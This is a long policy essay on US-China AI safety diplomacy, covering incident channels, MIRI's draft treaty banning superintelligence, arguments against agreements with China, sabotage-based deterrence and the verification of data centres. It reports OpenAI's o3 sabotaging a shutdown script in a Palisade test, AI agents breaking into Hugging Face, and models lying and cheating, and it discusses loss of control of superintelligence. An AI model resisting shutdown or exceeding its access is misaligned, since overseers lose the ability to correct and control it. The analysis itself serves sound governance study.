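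Even this exchange carries some risk. A large set of hacking tasks with automatic scoring can be used to measure whether a model can hack, but also to train it to do so. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety technology is often dual-use. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. But nobody can measure either gain with much confidence.

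The next step is for one government to notify the other, before a model is released, that its developer has tested whether it can help with cyberattacks. The notice would say when the test took place and which agreed method the developer used. The receiving government could compare the notices with the models that appear on the market. If it counted 12 releases and 9 notices, it could ask about the other three releases. It still could not tell whether the nine tests took place, and the count would not include models used only in-house.

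The governments may not have the information to put in such notices. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, pointed out in October that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broad power over its companies and has ordered safety tests, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

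At the third step, an outsider can confirm the result. The developer would first publish a *hash* of the model's weights, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. An inspector could then repeat part of the test on the model with that hash. If the developer had falsified 10 of the 100 results, an inspector who repeated 20 tasks chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. Because models do not give the same answer every time, the inspector would have to run each task repeatedly. A cryptographic proof might eventually confirm the result without giving the inspector access to the model.

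American secrecy would be an obstacle to a shared test. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, so that it can measure the model's cyber abilities against a benchmark. According to the Asia Society analysis, the benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal how the United States conducts cyber operations. The two governments would therefore need to write a separate test that each was willing to show the other, and it would probably measure less than the classified one.

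Cyberattacks are a hard topic to start with, because both governments carry out cyber operations and accuse each other of doing so. The Asia Society analysis suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier topics for an early exchange, because neither government wants third parties to acquire those weapons.

### Whether talk without obligations changes anything

The main objection is that governments can hold these meetings for years and change nothing. Kimmel favours talks in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* but gives reasons for doubt. China's military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon incident, although the two countries had a line for such crises. A 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking was short-lived. Either government might also want talks as a way to avoid acting, because a dialogue adds to a list of summit results,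 makes a country look responsible and can delay binding measures.

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, also polled two small groups of experts on 12 possible topics for the dialogue. One group was seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China. The other was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The samples are tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but it is a bad sign for this camp that the people who had negotiated with China were more pessimistic.

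Supporters of these measures reply that states need contacts and tested tools before they can agree anything stronger. RAND studied attempts to share technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It found that earlier engagement was important to American success with the Soviet Union, and that its absence hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. Three cases cannot prove much, and the United States and the Soviet Union may have talked more because they already wanted to cooperate.

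The history of nuclear testing supports the reply better. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiations produced no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. But scientists from both sides had already met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. Once the crisis had given both governments a motive to agree, negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks. Its scope depended largely on what the two sides could verify. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect for itself, and left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

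If that is the right lesson, it favours the more ambitious proposals. Regular meetings give officials contacts, but the two countries need joint technical work to produce tools they both trust. IFP recommends using the US-China AI Dialogue to prepare verification measures as well as guidelines. Saad Siddiqui, who co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper, told the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University that AI research institutions and national laboratories in different countries should work together. R Street would prefer an exchange that avoids anything verifiable. Officials would then know whom to call in a crisis but would be no better able to check what they were told. Neither government has publicly put verification tools on the Dialogue's agenda.

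## The case that only a binding treaty is enough

Some people's main fear is that developers will build a superintelligence and lose control of it. They think comparing test methods with China does almost nothing to reduce that danger. They want governments to stop anyone, anywhere, from building such a system, and they think this will take a binding treaty with inspections and penalties.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has developed this position in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. An earlier text was titled *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The change from "Treaty" to "Agreement" makes no legal difference, since the newer text still uses binding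 wording such as "shall" and "entering into force".

### Why one violation could be fatal

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They expect developers to lose control of it because nobody writes a model's goals by hand or can inspect a trained model to confirm what its goals are. Current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. People can notice and correct this in a weak system, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

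Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Scher and colleagues think 10% is enough for their argument, since the nuclear industry takes expensive precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

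If they are right, a treaty has to meet an unusually high standard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally considered a success, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built bombs outside it. The world survived those four failures. Suppose an AI treaty had a 90% chance of stopping any given secret project, and ten groups tried independently. The chance of stopping all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even with a 99% chance of stopping each project, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one got through.

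This argument depends on the claim that the first superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Someone who expects developers to keep control would see a violation as a rival gaining a very powerful weapon, which is alarming but would not necessarily destroy humanity.

### Why a state would cheat

A government might secretly develop more dangerous AI even though it could kill the country's own citizens. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft explains that more capable AI brings real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. Nobody knows which model will be the first to be too dangerous. A leader might accept a 2% chance of disaster in return for a decisive lead. If the competing countries take 30 such steps between them, the combined chance of disaster is about 45%.

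Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries gain if both pause, but each has an incentive to advance in secret. Monitoring deters cheating only if it reveals the cheating early enough for the other country to respond by restarting its own development.

The time a secret project would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months two years later. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the pause cannot work at all. Gan chose these numbers only for illustration, but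 the shrinking catch-up time is a good reason to limit chips as well as training.

Katzke (2025) disputes that states would gain by cheating. Katzke thinks the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If Katzke is right, governments need reliable information about each other more than punishments.

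Scher and colleagues call the incentives to defect "illusory", but they want penalties because some leaders will not see it that way. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a scenario in which either the United States or China is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. In this scenario, some other governments and technology companies are still drawn by the promise of unlimited wealth and power. MIRI concludes that threats cannot deter them, so the coalition must make it impossible for them to succeed.

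### Why settle the terms in advance

A secret project might need only months, which leaves little time to negotiate over who may inspect what. Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Once the treaty council orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

Agreeing on penalties beforehand is also meant to prevent a war. If one country destroyed another's data centre without any agreed rules, the second might reasonably treat it as an attack. The draft's parties would promise not to treat a limited strike against a superintelligence project as aggression. It is hard to know whether a government would keep that promise after its own facilities were struck.

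Voluntary measures do not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. An incident channel is used to report accidents that have already happened. Pre-release tests take place after training, when the dangerous model may already exist. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they say that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before developers train it.

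Restraint by one country would not gain much time either. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Gan's model puts it at twelve months, because a follower can no longer learn from a leader that has stopped. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else reached the frontier, but MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe could take decades.

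### What the draft would prohibit

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that would do the daily work.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
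| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version and MIRI's May 2026 summary keep the main thresholds. These are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took three times the permitted compute. Developers could go on running models they had already trained, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

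Governments would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the low numerical precision Scher and colleagues assume, which makes the chips faster, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

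The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards and could cap annual production. In Gan's model, the response time shortens as compute builds up, and a cap would slow that build-up.

The restrictions on research are the most unusual part of the draft. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 243, and a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹. That is below the monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in about three days. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

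The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread across many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit. Without a clear boundary, a government could claim that almost any machine-learning laboratory was violating the treaty, or that almost any of its own was complying.

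### What happens to violators and outsiders

The council could order a violator to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. That member would have to explain its action publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. The council would review the action.

The same measures would apply to countries that never joined, and members would generally refuse to sell those countries AI chips or chipmaking equipment. The draft justifies force against outsiders as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would probably dispute that self-defence covers a strike on a computing project that has not been used in an attack.

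A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face the threat of force.

These penalties are much weaker against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. A short-notice inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, gives the inspected country no such veto. A finding that either country had broken the treaty would apparently need that country's own vote as well. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring at declared sites and a requirement that both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance. But if one of them refused an inspection, the other would have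 to rely on its own power to respond, much as it would without a treaty.

### How it would begin

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to the treaty in stages, because they do not expect governments to sign the whole text at once. It starts with steps much like those that supporters of political commitments want. The two leaders would declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each government would start tracking its own chips. In the second stage, the two countries would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test the verification methods together before bringing the treaty into force. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

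The treaty could take effect before the best verification technology was ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing chips that could securely report their own use. Until then, foreign inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centres. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. A government would therefore lose computing power wherever verification fell short, which gives it a strong reason to help improve verification but also a strong reason not to sign.

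Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the powers to track researchers. They also judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously do enough AI research to speed up superintelligence by themselves. A treaty that came after models that did would have to police what people ran as well as what they trained, which would be much more intrusive.

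### A treaty that takes effect later

A government that doubts the danger might still agree to stop if certain conditions arose. Gan describes a proposal of this kind, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, let development continue until AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating, or tighter limits on chips.

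MIRI's *Summary* of its work on governance to avoid extinction describes a related idea, an "off switch". Governments would first build the legal and technical means to halt AI development, and decide later whether to use them. They could agree that a halt would start automatically after a warning sign, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

A conditional treaty requires less of governments at the start, but someone has to recognise the condition in time. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because no method reliably predicts when dangerous capabilities will appear. Waiting would also let chips spread and give governments more time to build secret data centres. The two governments might also disagree about whether the warning sign had appeared, at the point when one of them had the most to gain from continuing.

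A halt also needs a way to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole agreement would lapse. He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. He would let a country leave on 4 months' notice rather than 12, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about 4 months and members may need to respond to an outsider that is catching up.

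### Does the danger require a treaty, or only inspectors?

Most of this argument is about verification and enforcement, so it applies equally to a political commitment with the same inspectors and threats. Legal form plays no role in Gan's model, where the pause holds only if each country can detect cheating and restart in time. Finke similarly concludes that unless each great power holds a key that can shut down the others' chips, they would obey even a formal agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

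Still, a binding treaty would help with some practical problems. A government that wants to move private companies' chips and forbid certain research needs domestic law, and a treaty commits it to pass that law. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a statute in 1998 to apply it to American firms. A treaty might also outlast the leaders who signed it, which matters for a halt of several decades, though the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The size of the danger is therefore a reason for strong verification and enforcement, but it is a reason for a binding treaty only where governments cannot get them without one. Governments probably need a treaty for a long worldwide halt, but not for a short one between two countries.

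A treaty might be too slow for a short halt. The 2026 essay *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. It describes a scenario in which a president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and has two to four weeks to reach a rough deal with China. The deal would rely mainly on executive action, and each country would use spies, satellites and inspectors to watch the few data centres large enough to matter. The deal might allow three months to prepare something more like a treaty.

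### Whether governments would ever sign

The obvious objection is that no such treaty is on offer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and Trump rejected global rules on superintelligence at the Shenzhen summit. Some scholars also doubt that such a treaty would suit AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares plans for an international AI agency or monopoly with the failed proposals for international control of atomic energy after 1945, and suggests that governments might find it easier to channel AI's development than to restrict it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit.

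MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. Its main examples are wartime alliances. Britain allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler despite Churchill's lifelong opposition to communism, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that rivals can cooperate quickly against a common enemy. But in each case the enemy was an army that had already attacked, and the allies did not have to open their most valuable laboratories to each other. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and is not external in the same way.

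eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, describes a different proposal, in which middle powers would start a treaty without waiting for Washington and Beijing to change their minds. They would use trade restrictions to press others to join, but it is doubtful that smaller economies could put enough pressure on the United States or China.

The shock would also have to be bad enough to frighten governments but still leave them time to act. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a warning of roughly this kind. Before Xi's September visit, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged him and Trump to agree on an AI treaty. The two leaders only promised to set up an incident channel. A worse incident might persuade them to go further, and Scher and colleagues want the treaty text ready before it happens.

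## The case against relying on any agreement with a rival

A third camp thinks that even a signed treaty would leave the United States less safe. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat on any agreement that mattered while the United States complied. They want the United States to keep the means of making advanced AI away from China and develop its own AI as fast as possible. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

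### Why an agreement might help only China

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones, even if its rules looked equal on paper. In their view, the American legal system would generally make companies obey a treaty the United States had joined, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not have to. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, using its access to foreign markets while protecting its own.

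This objection is weaker against political commitments, which American developers could legally ignore too. Ignoring them might still be harder for American developers than for Chinese ones, because American journalists and employees are freer to expose breaches.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China strongly favors AI arms control because it is behind in both models and chips and gains from anything that slows the leader. Events since July do not fit this well. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry rebuked him. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, noted in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither the United States nor China agreed at that month's summit to slow anything. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt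 the same.

Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less compute and think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off. They see no crisis that would justify slowing down, and they are trying to move faster to close the gap. An honest slowdown would not close it. If the United States is eight months ahead and both countries stop for a year, it will still be about eight months ahead when they restart. China gains only if it cheats or if the United States stops alone.

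Another objection is that inspectors could not see enough to verify an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing email and help design a protein on the same day without any visible change in the data centre. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity. But their example supports only the narrower conclusion that inspecting hardware cannot verify a promise about how people *use* a model. A cap on training is different because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, whatever the model does afterwards.

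Dodge and Hochberg add that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. An inspector who could study a company's model closely enough to judge it might also learn how to copy it. American companies already worry about this. Semafor noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

Dodge and Hochberg cite the precedent of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of that material and expertise ended up helping weapons programmes. This is a good warning against sharing models or dual-use safety techniques, but it is less relevant to counting chips, which would reveal much less.

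Their last argument is historical. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but lacked the political will to stop it. They say the Soviet Union and later Russia also had very poor records on arms control. They do not weigh these failures against agreements that states kept. Most of their examples involve binding treaties, so these examples count at least as much against MIRI's proposal as against political commitments.

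### Denying China the means

Dodge and Hochberg instead propose controlling everything that goes into advanced AI. The United States and its allies would keep chips, chipmaking tools, chip designs, software, cloud services and skilled people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They would also try to control chips that have already left the factory.

They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think strict controls could make it ten. Taken literally, a ten-year half-life would leave a quarter of the advantage after 20 years, and a five-year half-life about 6%. If MIRI is right that making superintelligence safe could take decades, denying rivals these supplies would not, on its own, work for long enough.

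This plan appears to contradict itself. Dodge and Hochberg say nobody can inspect or cap computing power, but an export control is an attempt to cap another country's computing power. To enforce it, officials need to know where the chips went and who is using them.

Opponents of relying on an agreement could reply that export controls do not need the rival's consent. Washington can forbid its own companies to sell chips and press its allies to do the same, while inspectors can enter a Chinese data centre only if Beijing lets them in. Export controls can also be useful even when some chips are smuggled. Suppose China wants a million chips and smugglers deliver 300,000. China is still 700,000 short, and the United States has given up only the sales. Under a mutual cap that China evaded to the same extent, the United States would have limited its own chips as well.

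I think this reply works as a defence of export controls, but it does not support the broader claim that computing power is impossible to monitor.

 A system good enough to trace exported chips would also help to verify a cap.

Dodge and Hochberg supply evidence that the controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, allegedly for misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. A review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Customers in China also kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had barred the country. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of their article containing this evidence and the argument about inspection.)

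A larger case followed in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes how the smugglers allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers and removed labels with a hairdryer. Nvidia requires in-person checks on its high-end servers, but local salespeople often carry them out, and they have an incentive to keep selling.

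Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. S&P Global estimates that they lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). The US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve customers in China to identify their end users. It also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

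But the US government has let through more chips than any known smuggler has. It approved the sale of about 880,000 to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 80,000 chips, or one-eleventh as many. The licensed chips included the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful products, but none of its best.

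Denying China advanced chips therefore depends on Washington keeping to its policy for years, despite pressure from companies that want to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that bans strengthen Chinese chipmakers, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House hearing in April that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the race to the moon.

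Speed, the other half of the plan, does nothing about accidents in America's own laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to stop such technology from spreading, but they do not explain how building it faster would make it easier to control.

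### Distrust in Washington and Beijing

Members of Congress disagree about whether to deal with China, and not simply along party lines. When the two governments announced plans for talks in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and said that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

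John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, complained at the April hearing that Chinese companies buy what American export controls allow and steal the rest (盧, 2026, *美國會議員示警：中國不擇手段竊取美國AI技術*).

Others in Congress want to go much further than the Dialogue. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). Representative James Walkinshaw, also a Democrat, argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). That is a good argument for an incident channel, which requires little trust, but it would not reassure someone who fears that China would cheat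 on a pause.

Many in China have the opposite fear, that the United States will use AI safety to hold their country back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in The Korea Times, traces this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. Chinese officials suspect "AI safety" will be the next justification. In July, Xi spoke against "overstretching the national security concept".

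Amodei's September essay gave China more reason for suspicion. He wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

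Beijing can be angry without dismissing the risks of AI. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Lim (2026) similarly writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards.

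Each side can find support for its suspicions in what the other says and does. A Chinese official who fears containment can quote Dodge and Hochberg, who want to deny AI capability to China "as broadly as possible". An American who fears bad faith can cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets. China's premier had proposed a global AI cooperation body less than four months before the disclosure.

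Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese AI companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. The visit coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models. Companies with something to hide might refuse such a meeting, but so might companies that feared the visitors would help write further restrictions. The refusal fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

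Chip smuggling is evidence that large amounts of hardware can move without American officials noticing. It is poor evidence that China would break an agreement, because China never promised to obey American export controls. GZERO Media notes that Chinese vendors can legally sell the chips once they arrive.

Export controls can make talks harder but have not prevented them. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coldly to American proposals for safety talks, partly because it was unhappy about the controls. It later agreed to talk even though the controls remained.

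### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could also try to restrain its rival with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try.

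Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival's project succeeds, so the state has to know how far the project has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore holds that the regime would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Its historical examples include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Neither target was a superpower with a large nuclear arsenal, whereas the United States and China would each be targeting one.

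AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why it is hard to see enough of a rival's AI work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Work spread across a dozen or more laboratories is hard to follow, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it.

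A government could miss a new method that puts its rival far ahead, or it could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that one in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognise 90% of real bids but also wrongly flag 10% of the other projects. For every 50 projects, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and 4.9 harmless projects. If the government attacked every flagged project, roughly five out of six attacks would hit a harmless one.

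Better spying would reduce these errors, but the same access would let a government steal its rival's methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both countries down, but warns that if better security made projects resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a project for long.

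Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not any government adopts it as a policy, and governments should try to make it less dangerous. The original proposal includes communication and verification between the rivals, partly so that neither attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Deterrence can start without an agreement, but keeping it stable would probably require some of the same checks as an agreement.

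It also conflicts with Dodge and Hochberg's plan for the United States to go as fast as possible to stay ahead of China in military AI. China could see this as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter, and would have more reason to attack as the United States came closer to succeeding.

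## Can the use of declared data centres be checked?

Suppose a Chinese company reports that one of its data centres spent October answering customers' questions and trained no models. To confirm this, an American inspector needs evidence that the chips did the reported work and nothing else. The company will want to provide that evidence without revealing its model.

Baker and colleagues suggest doing the sensitive checks inside a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers cut off from the outside world. The inspecting country would supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The inspected country would control everything that leaves the building and let out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", so that the model itself doesn't leak. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things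 still to be built.

### Six sources of evidence

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues sorted the possible checks into six "layers". Each layer is a group of similar checks that, if fully developed, could cover everything a rival needs to know, including whether there are unreported sites.

| Layer | What it can show | What it needs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip features** | Which code, data and model each chip used | Chips that sign a record of their own work and resist tampering | Attackers have often broken such features, and existing chips may need replacing |
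| **Network taps** | Whether the data passing between chips fits the reported work | Devices that both countries have examined | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| **Physical sensors** | Roughly how much work the chips did, and of what kind | Meters on the chips, and a trusted cluster to analyse the readings | Large margins of error and unsolved technical problems |
| **Whistleblowers** | Any violation that an employee knows about | A safe, confidential way to report | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
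| **Interviews** | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to the staff | People may lie without being caught |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies and intercepts reveal | No permission from the other country | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Chip features would give the most exact evidence, and many AI chips already have the functions this requires. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. *Confidential Computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the American developer Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

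But a country under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and has plenty of time to attack them. Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Nobody can patch a flaw in a chip's physical design, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In a deal between the United States and China, one side may also distrust whoever designed or made the chip.

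The layers that rely on people need no new technology. Their strength depends mostly on how many people a secret project involves. For example, if each person who knew about it had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Large training runs have usually needed big teams, but a government could pick a small, loyal one, and AI now does a growing share of the work.

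Baker and colleagues want six layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently of the others, all six would miss only one violation in 64 on average. They describe their layers as "largely" independent, which seems fair for a network tap and a whistleblower. It is less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, because the employees too loyal to report a violation are also the most likely to lie about it in an interview.

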